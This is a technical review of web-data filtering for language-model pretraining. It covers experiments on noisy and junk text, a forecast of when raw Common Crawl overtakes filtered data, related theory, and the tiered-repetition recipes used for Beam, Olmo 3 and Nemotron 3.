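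Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, found similar robustness with longer training on cleaner text. They trained 124-million-parameter models, the size of the smallest GPT-2, on 8 billion tokens of OpenWebText with random tokens mixed in. Loss on clean text rose by about 0.2% when random tokens made up 5% of the training data, and by about 1% when they made up 20%. On Wikipedia and arXiv text, the models trained with noise had lower loss than the one trained without it.

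Ru and colleagues argue that random text does little damage because it never looks like real text, so learning about one hardly changes a model's predictions for the other. The same reasoning might explain why models can learn many languages at once.

They also tested how well the models' internal representations could be used to classify texts, for example by sentiment. Average accuracy on four tasks was 71.2% without noise and 71.3% with 20% noise. Random tokens drawn from a narrow band of the vocabulary raised the loss on clean text less than ordinary random tokens did, but accuracy fell to 69.8%, though only with the simpler of the two classifiers they tried. This is weak evidence that loss doesn't always reflect changes that matter for a task.

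In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) got a less reassuring result when they trained models on made-up biographies and measured how many facts the models could store. When seven eighths of the training tokens came from junk biographies, the models stored far fewer of the useful facts unless they were trained for much longer. Adding a special token to the start of every useful document, much as a web address marks a page from Wikipedia, restored most of the lost capacity. With this token, 300 exposures to each useful fact gave the same capacity as 100 exposures without junk.

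The kind of junk probably explains much of the difference. A model can easily recognise random strings and ignore them. A junk biography looks like a useful one, so the model uses capacity to store it unless it has some way to tell the two apart. Web pages include both kinds of junk. The result also suggests keeping the weak pages and labelling the good ones instead of filtering, as *Introspective X Training* recommends.

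### The forecast for all of Common Crawl

The 670-million-token sample is tiny compared with the 240 trillion tokens in DCLM-Pool, so Mohri and colleagues measured how the crossover moves as the pool grows. They compared only raw text and text filtered with the RefinedWeb rules. For each model size and pool size, they looked for the shortest training run on raw text that beat the best loss the same model could reach on the filtered text with any amount of training.

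For the 1-billion-parameter model, the crossover came after roughly one pass with a pool of 670 million tokens, three passes with a pool of 2 billion, and ten with a pool of 10 billion. The other columns are calculated from these numbers.

| Pool | Passes needed | Training tokens | Training tokens per parameter | FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 670 million | 1 | 0.67 billion | 0.7 | 4 × 10¹⁸ |
| 2 billion | 3 | 6 billion | 6 | 4 × 10¹⁹ |
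| 10 billion | 10 | 100 billion | 100 | 6 × 10²⁰ |

A pool 15 times larger needed about 150 times as much compute to reach the crossover. Smaller models needed more passes than larger ones, and the 80-million-parameter model never reached the crossover on the largest pool.

To extend this to 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues tried two assumptions about the training run. One was 600 training tokens per parameter, and the other was four passes over the pool, a number they took from Muennighoff and colleagues. Each gave a nearly straight line when they plotted compute against pool size on logarithmic scales, and both lines reached 240 trillion tokens near 10³⁰ FLOPs.

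The two forecasts agree on the compute but, by the usual estimate of FLOPs, imply very different runs:

| Assumption | Parameters | Training tokens | Passes over the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 tokens per parameter | 17 trillion | 10,000 trillion | 42 |
| Four passes | 170 trillion | 960 trillion | 4 |

The 17-trillion-parameter model is closer to current practice but still many times larger than most models in use. If both forecasts are right, a model ten times larger reaches the crossover with about a tenth as many training tokens.

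Mohri and colleagues compare 10³⁰ FLOPs with about 5 × 10²⁶ for the largest training runs, so the crossover needs some 2,000 times as much compute. The 5 × 10²⁶ figure is the estimate for xAI's Grok 4. The current record is about 9.4 × 10²⁶, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, according to estimates by the research organisation Epoch AI that Our World in Data publishes. This reduces the factor to about 1,060.

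How soon developers could close the gap depends on whether training compute keeps growing as it has. It has grown about 4.3 times a year for notable models since 2010, according to Our World in Data, and about 5 times a year for frontier language models since 2020, according to Epoch AI. At either rate, a training run would reach 10³⁰ FLOPs in 2031. This is consistent with a forecast cited by Mohri and colleagues that runs will reach 10²⁹ FLOPs by 2030.

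The date is a rough guide at best. According to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, the compute estimates cover fine-tuning as well as pretraining, and many of the newest leading models have no estimate. Some developers also train strong models with much less compute. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used no more than 10²⁶ FLOPs, including the training after pretraining, according to an article by Anthropic's chief science officer (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*), quoted in a forum post (backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*). For those models, the crossover would take at least 10,000 times as much compute.

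### How much the forecast can bear

The largest pool tested is 24,000 times smaller than DCLM-Pool. The 1-billion-parameter model reached the crossover on the tested pool after about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, over a billion times less compute than the forecast. Mohri and colleagues report an R² above 0.99 for both fits, but each line is fitted to at most five points, one per model size. Some of those points rely on projected crossovers, because the training run ended before the curves met.

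The estimate of 10³⁰ FLOPs is sensitive to small errors in the slope because it extrapolates so far. By interpolation between rows of the crossover table, the 1-billion-parameter model needs four passes at a pool of about 3 billion tokens, which takes about 7 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs. To reach 10³⁰ FLOPs at 240 trillion tokens, compute has to grow as the pool size to the power of 2.07. An exponent of 1.97 would put the crossover at about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOPs, and 2.17 would put it at about 3 × 10³⁰. Newer crawls also enlarge the pool, and at the same scaling, doubling it would roughly quadruple the compute needed.

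Comparing raw text only with RefinedWeb makes the forecast favourable to raw text. A looser filter leaves more text to learn from, so raw text may need more compute to overtake it. The five-filter comparison included looser filters, but only on the smallest sample. A mild filter, such as one that removes only gibberish and exact copies, could therefore still be ahead at 10³⁰ FLOPs. Mohri and colleagues acknowledge that they could not search all possible subsets.

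The filtered datasets might also have done better with stronger weight decay. Mohri and colleagues tuned it between 0.1 and 0.5, far below the value that Kim and colleagues found best for models much too large for their data. Filtered text has to be repeated more often than raw text, so it would probably benefit more from a higher value. Nobody has rerun the comparison with stronger weight decay.

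The small samples also contain far fewer duplicates than the full archive. Mohri and colleagues do not expect this to change their conclusion, but Chudnovsky and colleagues' experiments on repeated text give some reason to doubt this.

The main results are all measured by loss, which can favour looser filters, as Nait Saada and colleagues' tests showed. In an appendix, Mohri and colleagues repeated the comparisons using accuracy on PIQA, ARC-Easy and SocialIQA, a test of social reasoning. The trends were roughly the same but much noisier, and models trained on so little text can answer only easy questions. It is unknown whether raw text would also do better than filtered text on a harder test such as MMLU.

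Mohri and colleagues either included or excluded each page, without weighting pages or using a curriculum, which sets the order in which the model sees the text. A developer can instead keep weak text but sample it less often, as Reflection AI did for Beam, so the best alternative to a strict filter may be an uneven mixture rather than raw text. Mohri and colleagues also tested only dense models, which use every parameter for every token, and did no training after pretraining. They note that mixture-of-experts models may be less stable and need more careful data selection.

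These doubts are more about when the crossover happens than whether it can happen. The experiments give direct evidence that large models trained for long enough can learn from text that standard filters throw away. But developers today have too much text for this to matter much. The same rule implies that a run of GPT-6 Astra's size would be past the crossover only if the raw pool had about 8 trillion tokens or fewer. With 240 trillion available, the developer can instead select from the whole archive. The result could matter sooner for a language or subject with little text, but Mohri and colleagues did not test such a case.

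### Why scale might change the value of filtering

A plausible explanation is that a large model has room to handle bad text separately, while a small one has to compromise. Mohri and colleagues prove a version of this for a very simple model that multiplies its input by a matrix. The rank of the matrix, r, limits how many independent patterns the model can represent, so it plays the role of model size. The data come from several tasks whose inputs do not overlap, and each task needs one pattern. The error that the model cannot avoid is

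excess error = the sum of σ² over all patterns after the r strongest

where σ² measures how much a pattern contributes to the data. If r is at least the number of patterns, the excess error is zero.

Suppose there are two equally difficult tasks, good text and junk, and a pattern's σ² is its share of the data. The table shows what happens to the good text.

| Mixture | Model with room for one pattern | Model with room for two |
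|---|---|---|
| Good text only | learns the good text | learns the good text |
| 80% good, 20% junk | learns the good text, ignores the junk | learns both |
| 20% good, 80% junk | learns the junk, fails on the good text | learns both |

In the last row, filtering helps the small model and makes no difference to the larger one. Mohri and colleagues found roughly the same pattern when they added large amounts of shuffled text. The proof assumes unlimited data and inputs that a model can tell apart perfectly, so it explains why low-quality text might not harm a large model but not why it might help. The first token is an exception because the second assumption fails there, as the model has no earlier text to show which task it is on.

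*How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022), an earlier theory paper by one of the same researchers, makes a related point about datasets in which several people label each item. People usually clean such data by combining the labels into one, for example by majority vote. This discards information, since votes of six to four and ten to none produce the same label. Models that could learn how people label did better and learned faster with the uncleaned labels, while other models did better with cleaned labels, which are more robust but lead to slower learning.

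Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2025), in *Why Less is More (Sometimes)*, derived exact formulas for when discarding data helps. The learner is a linear classifier, which separates points in d dimensions into two classes with a flat boundary. A "generator" labels the training points using a boundary that may be tilted away from the true one. A tilt of 9 degrees mislabels 5% of the points. A "pruner" selects which points to keep using its own boundary. It might keep only the hard examples, which lie close to that boundary.

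With n points to choose from, the result depends mainly on n/d and on the quality of the labels:

| | Good labels | Poor labels |
|---|---|---|
| Few examples per dimension | keep everything | keep everything |
| Many examples per dimension | keep a small set of hard examples | keep everything |

Their simulations matched the formulas closely, with an average error of 1.8% across 15 settings.

A linear classifier has one parameter per dimension, so n/d is the number of examples per parameter. Mohri and colleagues' results fit the left-hand column. The 670-million-token sample has about 45 tokens per parameter for the 15-million-parameter model, where filtered data did better, and 0.7 for the 1-billion-parameter model, where it did worse. All of DCLM-Pool would provide 240 tokens per parameter for a trillion-parameter model. This comparison is only an analogy, because the theory covers linear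 models trained on examples selected by difficulty, whereas web filters select for quality and language models are far from linear.

Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, took a more direct route and added a quality term to the scaling law:

loss = A/N^α + B/(D^β · Q^γ) + E

Q is the share of documents that are intact, and β here is the exponent for data, not model size. To fit the formula, they took samples of C4 with 100 million, 1 billion and 10 billion tokens and damaged up to half of the documents by replacing half the tokens in each with random ones. They trained a small model of fixed size for one pass over each version, 63 runs in total. The fitted values of β and γ were both about 0.40.

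With their fitted constants, damaging half the documents raises the loss by these amounts:

| Training tokens | Increase in loss |
|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.31 |
| 1 billion | 0.13 |
| 10 billion | 0.05 |

The increase shrinks by a factor of about 2.5 each time the amount of data grows tenfold, so clean text matters less in absolute terms for larger training runs.

Under this formula, D tokens of quality Q are worth D × Q^(γ/β) clean tokens. Since γ and β are nearly equal, 10 billion tokens with half the documents damaged are worth about 5 billion clean ones, the amount a perfect filter would leave. By this estimate, the damaged half adds almost nothing but does no further harm, so filtering saves training time without improving the final model. Because β is about as far below 1 as γ, the effective amount of data falls about as fast as quality does, although Subramanyam and colleagues interpret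 a γ below 1 as a sign that it falls more slowly.

This helps explain the junk tests. Raw text should eventually tie with filtered text if the discarded pages have no training value, as nearly happened with the random strings, and should eventually win if they have even a little, as happened with most of the shuffled mixtures. But Subramanyam and colleagues kept the model size fixed and never repeated text, so we cannot tell from their law whether a larger model tolerates more junk.

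### Wrong text is different from irrelevant text

Plausible but false text is a different problem from the useless or strange text discussed so far. If the training data gives Copenhagen as the capital of France often enough, the model will learn this error, and more capacity would only help it learn the error more precisely.

Mohri and colleagues describe this with a simple model of prediction. To answer a question, a well-trained model takes a vote among the training examples most similar to it. Let P be the weighted share of those examples that give the right answer, and let r be the share of wrong examples that a filter keeps, divided by the share of right examples that it keeps. Filtering then lowers the loss on the question by

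−log(P + (1 − P) × r)

The filter helps only if r is below 1, that is, if it removes a larger share of the wrong examples than of the right ones. Irrelevant pages do not enter the formula, because they are not similar to the question.

| Share of right examples (P) | Ratio r | Effect of filtering on loss |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | falls by 0.29 |
| 92% | 0.5 | falls by 0.04 |
| 92% | 0 (removes every wrong example) | falls by 0.08 |
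| 92% | 2 | rises by 0.08 |

A strict filter can easily produce the case in the last row. If it discards 99% of the text, it may remove nearly all the correct examples for some obscure question and happen to keep a wrong one.

Mohri and colleagues estimated the 92% from real pages. They searched Common Crawl for documents with keywords from questions in four MMLU subjects and had OpenAI's GPT-5 mini judge whether each document supported or contradicted the correct answer. For medical genetics, an average of 2.80 documents supported the answer and 0.23 contradicted it. The averages were 2.03 and 0.14 for astronomy, and 5.89 and 0 for world religions. Most of the documents did neither. So even a perfect filter for truth would help little on these subjects.

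The check is brief, and the researchers chose subjects with rare keywords, which makes matching easier but probably favours specialist pages. Results might be worse for health advice or politics. Common filters would not necessarily help there, because they score how a page is written or how closely it resembles certain examples, and a fluent but false page can score well on both.

The share of wrong text could also rise in newer crawls as language models write more of the web. DCLM-Pool stops before 2023 and probably contains little model-written text, and Mohri and colleagues say it is unclear whether more would do harm. Dohmatob and colleagues tested a related case by repeatedly retraining an image classifier on labels it had produced itself. Its accuracy fell from round to round when it trained on every image, but held steady when it trained only on hard images whose labels passed a check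 for correctness. Web pages written by many different models are a less extreme case than a model that learns only from itself, but a filter that can recognise mistakes could still be useful there however large the model becomes.

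## How do developers of large models select web data now?

The developers of Beam, Olmo 3 and the Nemotron 3 models all still filter Common Crawl heavily, though raw text may work better than filtered text at some much larger scale. In 2025 and 2026, they have changed how they use the quality scores. A developer who follows the DCLM recipe keeps every page above a cutoff and gives each one the same weight. Newer recipes drop the worst pages, use middling ones at most about once, and repeat the best ones several times.

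### Beam's path from raw pages to training text

Reflection AI pretrained Beam on 23.8 trillion tokens and published the figures for each filtering step in the *Beam Model Technical Report* of November 2026. The company began with 245 billion HTML pages from outside providers and from the part of Common Crawl it considered most valuable. It extracted the text with its own parser because open-source parsers often damage or drop formulas and code. Removing exact duplicates left 97 billion pages.

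Reflection AI then sorted the pages by subject. Three small classifiers scored every page for mathematics, for code and for STEM (other scientific and technical text). Each page went into the first group, in that order, whose threshold it passed. A fastText language identifier divided the rest into English and other languages. With so many pages, even a small error rate would fill the technical groups with ordinary pages, so the company repeatedly refined the classifiers using pages on which they disagreed with a large model.

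Each group then went through its own deduplication and rules, and every group except mathematics also went through a quality classifier. The table gives the tokens left after each step, in trillions, excluding pages in other languages.

| Group | Exact deduplication | Fuzzy deduplication | Rules | Classifier | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.86 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 35% |
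| Code | 2.42 | 1.17 | 0.96 | 0.46 | 19% |
| STEM | 6.91 | 3.99 | 3.38 | 2.29 | 33% |
| English | 100.8 | 47.0 | 14.9 | 6.7 | 6.6% |

Fuzzy deduplication removed 54 trillion tokens of English text, the rules 32 trillion and the classifier 8 trillion. Most of the reduction came from the simpler methods, although the classifier ran last, when there was less text left to remove. The 6.6% is not comparable with the 1.6% of DCLM-Pool that DCLM-Baseline keeps, because DCLM-Pool includes exact duplicates and text in other languages.

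For English, the classifier step keeps the top nine of 20 quality tiers, as described earlier. Beam's final mixture contains only 5.5 trillion unique English tokens, probably because later steps removed more duplicates and text that overlapped with test sets.

### Why technical pages have their own rules

Most pipelines apply the Gopher rules to every page near the start. To see what this would have done to Beam, Reflection AI applied the rules, at their usual thresholds, to the technical web text in the final mixture. The rules would have removed 80–88% of the tokens in each of the three technical groups, a total of about 1.8 trillion tokens, or 13% of the unique text Beam trained on.

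Several of the thresholds are probably responsible. The Gopher rules require at least 80% of a page's words to contain a letter, but in "x = 3 + 4 = 7" only one of the seven words does. They allow at most one hash sign for every ten words, and Python comments start with hash signs. The limits on repeated lines and phrases also penalise tables and code, which repeat for good reasons. The test measured how much text the rules would have removed, but not how much that text improved Beam.

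*FLUX* describes a pipeline for ordinary English pages that deletes bad lines where it can and rejects a page if the deleted lines make up more than 5% of its tokens. It left 27.2 billion tokens after deduplication, compared with 24.8 billion for the DCLM rules and 24.5 billion for FineWeb's. Models of 530 million parameters scored 45.5 when trained on the FLUX text, 44.4 on DCLM's and 44.3 on FineWeb's. A one-point difference at that size could be noise, so the extra text is the clearer gain.

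### Choosing rules by their efficiency

Instead of using thresholds from earlier papers, Reflection AI searched for rules that suited each group of pages. A large model first rated a random sample of thousands of pages per group from 0 to 4. The company then compared candidate rules by their filter efficiency:

efficiency = (mean rating of the kept text − mean rating of all the text) / share of tokens removed

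Longer pages count for more in both means. Suppose the text has a mean rating of 1.5. A rule that removes 20% of the tokens and raises the mean to 1.8 has an efficiency of 0.3/0.2 = 1.5, while a rule that removes half the tokens and raises the mean to 2.0 has an efficiency of 0.5/0.5 = 1.0. Removing text at random has an expected efficiency of zero.

The formula for efficiency simplifies to the mean rating of the kept text minus the mean rating of the removed text, because the overall mean is a weighted average of the two. In the example, the removed text has a mean rating of 0.3 under the first rule and 1.0 under the second. A rule can therefore have a high efficiency while removing almost nothing, so developers cannot use efficiency alone to decide how much text to discard.

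The search had four steps:

1. Apply basic limits on page length and average word length.
2. Try many rules with one or two conditions and calculate the efficiency of each on the pages that are left.
3. Read some of the pages that the best candidates would remove and keep, then choose a rule, adjusting its threshold if necessary.
4. Apply the rule and repeat, until the remaining candidates are too inefficient to justify losing more text.

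The resulting rules removed 68% of the English text that reached them, but only 45% of the mathematics, 18% of the code and 15% of the STEM text. The later classifier step also differed between groups. For code, Reflection AI removed a page only if it both had a low quality score and failed a rule.

This method depends heavily on the large model's ratings. If the model rates a certain style higher, as Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz's tests suggest for the ratings behind FineWeb-Edu, a rule that removes other styles will look efficient.

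### Testing a classifier before training on its choices

Reflection AI planned to give each quality tier a different weight, so it needed a classifier that ranked pages well across the whole range, not only near the cutoff as a keep-or-drop filter requires.

Reflection AI first wrote a prompt that had a strong language model decide whether to keep or reject a page. On a small set of pages labelled by people, the model's decisions agreed with the human labels with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Reflection AI then used the model's labels to train its two classifiers, the fastText one and the one it designed itself. It drew the pages for labelling from a sample of 522 million, giving extra weight to rare formats and to pages of medium or high quality.

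The company compared them with the DCLM and FineWeb-Edu classifiers in three quick tests. The first two use AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a good page above a bad one, where 0.5 is guessing. The first test uses ordinary web pages labeled by the judge, and the second uses a small set of tricky pages with clear labels, chosen by people, such as well-written pages on taboo subjects. The third test measures the rank correlation between each classifier's scores and a large model's ordering of about 100 pages, which the model produced by comparing them in pairs.

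| Test | DCLM | FineWeb-Edu | fastText, new labels | Reflection AI's own design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's labels (AUC) | 0.595 | 0.664 | 0.850 | 0.949 |
| Hand-picked pages (AUC) | 0.648 | 0.517 | 0.746 | 0.913 |
| Ranking of 100 pages (correlation) | 0.017 | 0.371 | 0.687 | 0.878 |

The first test favours Reflection AI's classifiers because they were trained on labels from the judge used in that test. The hand-picked pages are a more independent check, and the company's own classifier design still did much better on them than the others. The fastText column shows that part of the improvement comes from the labels and part from the classifier's design.

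DCLM's classifier barely correlated with the large model's ranking, yet text chosen with it has raised benchmark scores in many experiments. Agreement with a judge is therefore an unreliable guide to how useful text is for training, and Reflection AI treated training runs as its main test. In those runs, its own classifier had a compute multiplier of 1.35 over DCLM's on held-out web pages, and the classifiers ranked in the same order as in the quick tests. DCLM's developers chose their classifier for its benchmark results, so the gap might be different on benchmarks.

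### Olmo 3 and graded repetition

Beam's tiers and weights follow a method that the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which publishes its data and code, developed for its Olmo 3 models. For the previous generation, Ai2 used a simple cutoff to select web text for a late stage of training. It raised the threshold of DCLM's classifier until about 66% of the web text from pretraining remained (*2 OLMo 2 Furious*, 2025). The pretraining text had already passed DCLM's 10% filter, so this left roughly the top 7% of pages.

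Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe a more gradual approach that started with 252.6 billion documents from 104 Common Crawl snapshots. Rules and an English filter left 38.7 billion, removing exact copies left 12.8 billion, and removing near copies left 9.8 billion. Cutting out repeated passages of 500 bytes or more then left 9.7 billion documents and about 8.1 trillion tokens.

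This deduplication discards a useful signal, since Fang and colleagues found that documents with many copies tend to be better. Ettinger and colleagues cite that finding but preferred to remove the copies and then repeat the best pages.

They sorted the documents into 24 topics and split each topic into 20 quality tiers, giving 480 groups. Their quality classifier follows DCLM's recipe, with chat transcripts added to the examples of good text. They then had to decide how much text to take from each topic and how to divide that amount among its quality tiers.

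To choose a mixture of topics, one group of developers trained many models of 30 million parameters, each for 3 billion tokens on a different mixture. They used the results to predict which mixture would give the lowest loss on test answers. The predicted mixture contained far more science and software than the web does. In models of 1 billion parameters, it lowered the loss by an average of 0.056 bits per byte, although the loss rose slightly on 13 of the 54 tests.

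Within a topic, a curve sets the number of copies of each page:

f(x) = C·(x − a)^p·e^(λ(x − a)) for x ≥ a, and 0 for x < a

Here x is the page's quality percentile, written as a fraction. Ettinger and colleagues set a to 0.4, which drops the bottom 40% of every topic. A computer search finds values of C, p and λ that supply the required number of tokens without using the top tier more than seven times on average.

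Suppose a topic holds 100 billion tokens and the mixture also needs 100 billion from it. In the simplest case, with p = 1 and λ = 0, C has to be about 5.6, and the tiers appear this often:

| Quality percentile | Average copies of each page |
|---|---|
| 0–40 | 0 |
| 40–45 | 0.14 |
| 55–60 | 0.97 |
| 75–80 | 2.1 |
| 95–100 | 3.2 |

An average of 0.14 means that about one page in seven appears once.

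Graded repetition, or repeating better pages more often, makes sense if training on an excellent page a second time helps a model more than training on a mediocre page once. For example, if the second pass over the excellent page gives 0.9 times the benefit of the first, and one pass over the mediocre page gives 0.6 times that benefit, a developer with a fixed number of training tokens should repeat the excellent page. With a single quality cutoff, the developer can do this only by also repeating every other page kept, including those just above the cutoff.

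Ettinger and colleagues compared the curve with single cutoffs by training 1-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each. They repeated data as often as each cutoff would require in a run that took 4.5 trillion tokens from the full pool. The scores are losses on test answers in bits per byte, so lower is better.

| Selection | Repetition | General questions | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
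| Top 50% | 1.1 times | 1.042 | 0.863 | 0.943 |
| Top 30% | 1.8 times | 1.031 | 0.870 | 0.880 |
| Top 10% | 5.6 times | 1.041 | 0.858 | 0.939 |
| Top 5% | 11.1 times | 1.065 | 0.843 | 0.930 |
| Olmo 3 curve | varies by tier | 1.000 | 0.740 | 0.719 |

The curve gave the lowest loss in all three areas. Among the single cutoffs, the top 30% did best on general questions and code, and the top 5% did best on mathematics.

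The size of the gain is less certain. In a second set of runs, repeating text by quality without the new topic mixture gave losses of 1.022 on general questions, 0.821 on mathematics and 0.809 on code. If the two sets are comparable, the lead over the best cutoff shrinks to about 1%, 3% and 8%, respectively. Adding the topic mixture lowered the second set's losses to 0.993, 0.758 and 0.783.

The final Olmo 3 mixture takes 4.5 trillion tokens from a web pool of 8.1 trillion, but uses only about a third of the pool's documents. If those documents are of typical length, each one appears in the mixture about 1.7 times on average. The pool had enough text to avoid repetition, so Ettinger and colleagues repeated pages by choice.

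### Beam's gentler curve

Reflection AI could not be as selective, because it wanted more English web tokens for training than its selected tiers held. It tried several curves over the top nine tiers. The 10% saving described earlier came from an exponential curve that repeats the best text about twice.

Reflection AI's limit of two is much lower than Olmo 3's limit of seven, but the two are hard to compare. Reflection AI used a different classifier, dropped 55% of the text instead of 40%, and had already moved most technical pages into other groups. Beam's mixture gives technical text its own share of the tokens and more passes, whereas Olmo 3's curve has to favour good science pages within the web pool.

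### Tiers at Nvidia and in smaller projects

Nvidia also gives better text more weight, but changes the mixture during training. Its largest recent model, described in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), has 55 billion active parameters and trained on 20 trillion tokens, which comes to about 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, twice Beam's pretraining compute. The mixture favoured variety for the first 15 trillion tokens and quality for the last 5 trillion. Web text and its reworded versions made up about 49% of the first mixture and 38% of the second.

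That web text comes from the high, medium-high and medium groups of the Nemotron-CC scheme. Nvidia left out the two lowest tiers, which held about 30% of the tokens in the original dataset. According to *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), sources of similar estimated quality get similar weights, and better ones get proportionally more. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports that, for a smaller model in the same family, Nvidia switched to the higher-quality mixture only after 94% of the training. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), that mixture is still used, supplying 20% of the tokens in an extra training stage for software engineering. The other 80% are mostly code and long documents.

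Smaller teams can skip most of this work by reusing Nvidia's tiers. *daVinci-LLM* (2026) takes its main web corpus, about 4.28 trillion tokens, from the original pages in Nemotron-CC.

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loop the Loopies!*, used only the high-quality part of a newer version, about 570 billion tokens, and trained on it for four epochs. They did so because their earlier work found that repeating good text could be more effective than a single pass over a larger but weaker corpus. Their Loopie models have 2 billion and 0.6 billion active parameters, so this stage's 2.28 trillion tokens come to at least 1,100 per active parameter. Fang and colleagues found that repetition harms models less when they have many tokens per parameter, which makes four epochs a fairly safe choice here. By the effective-data formula, the four epochs are equivalent to about 2.1 trillion fresh tokens.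 The same recipe might suit a much larger model less well.

### What developers keep to themselves

Published recipes vary widely in how much of them an outsider could reproduce. Ai2 released Olmo 3's data pools, final mixtures and processing tools. Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026) trained a model on about 27 trillion tokens, and in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* they list how many times they used each source and which sources they considered but left out. They observe that most developers who release a model's weights disclose little more about its training data than the total number of tokens.

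Reflection AI discloses far more than that, but outsiders could not rebuild Beam's web text. The company does not name its crawl providers or judge models, and its parser and best quality classifier are its own. Other researchers can reuse the idea of filter efficiency or test a similar curve, but they cannot check the 1.35 multiplier directly.

Developers of closed models usually disclose even less. *OLMo* (2024) notes that developers often withhold the pretraining data of even open models, "let alone closed models". Without this information, outsiders cannot tell what share of the web a developer kept, how it scored pages or how often it repeated them.

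The lack of public data recipes for the largest models matters most for deciding whether filters should loosen as training runs grow. Mizrahi and colleagues' main formula reaches 100% retention at about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOPs. That is more than the pretraining compute of Nemotron 3 Ultra but less than that of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a closed model, which Epoch AI estimates at about 140 times Nemotron's. The data recipes of runs large enough to test this prediction are therefore not public.
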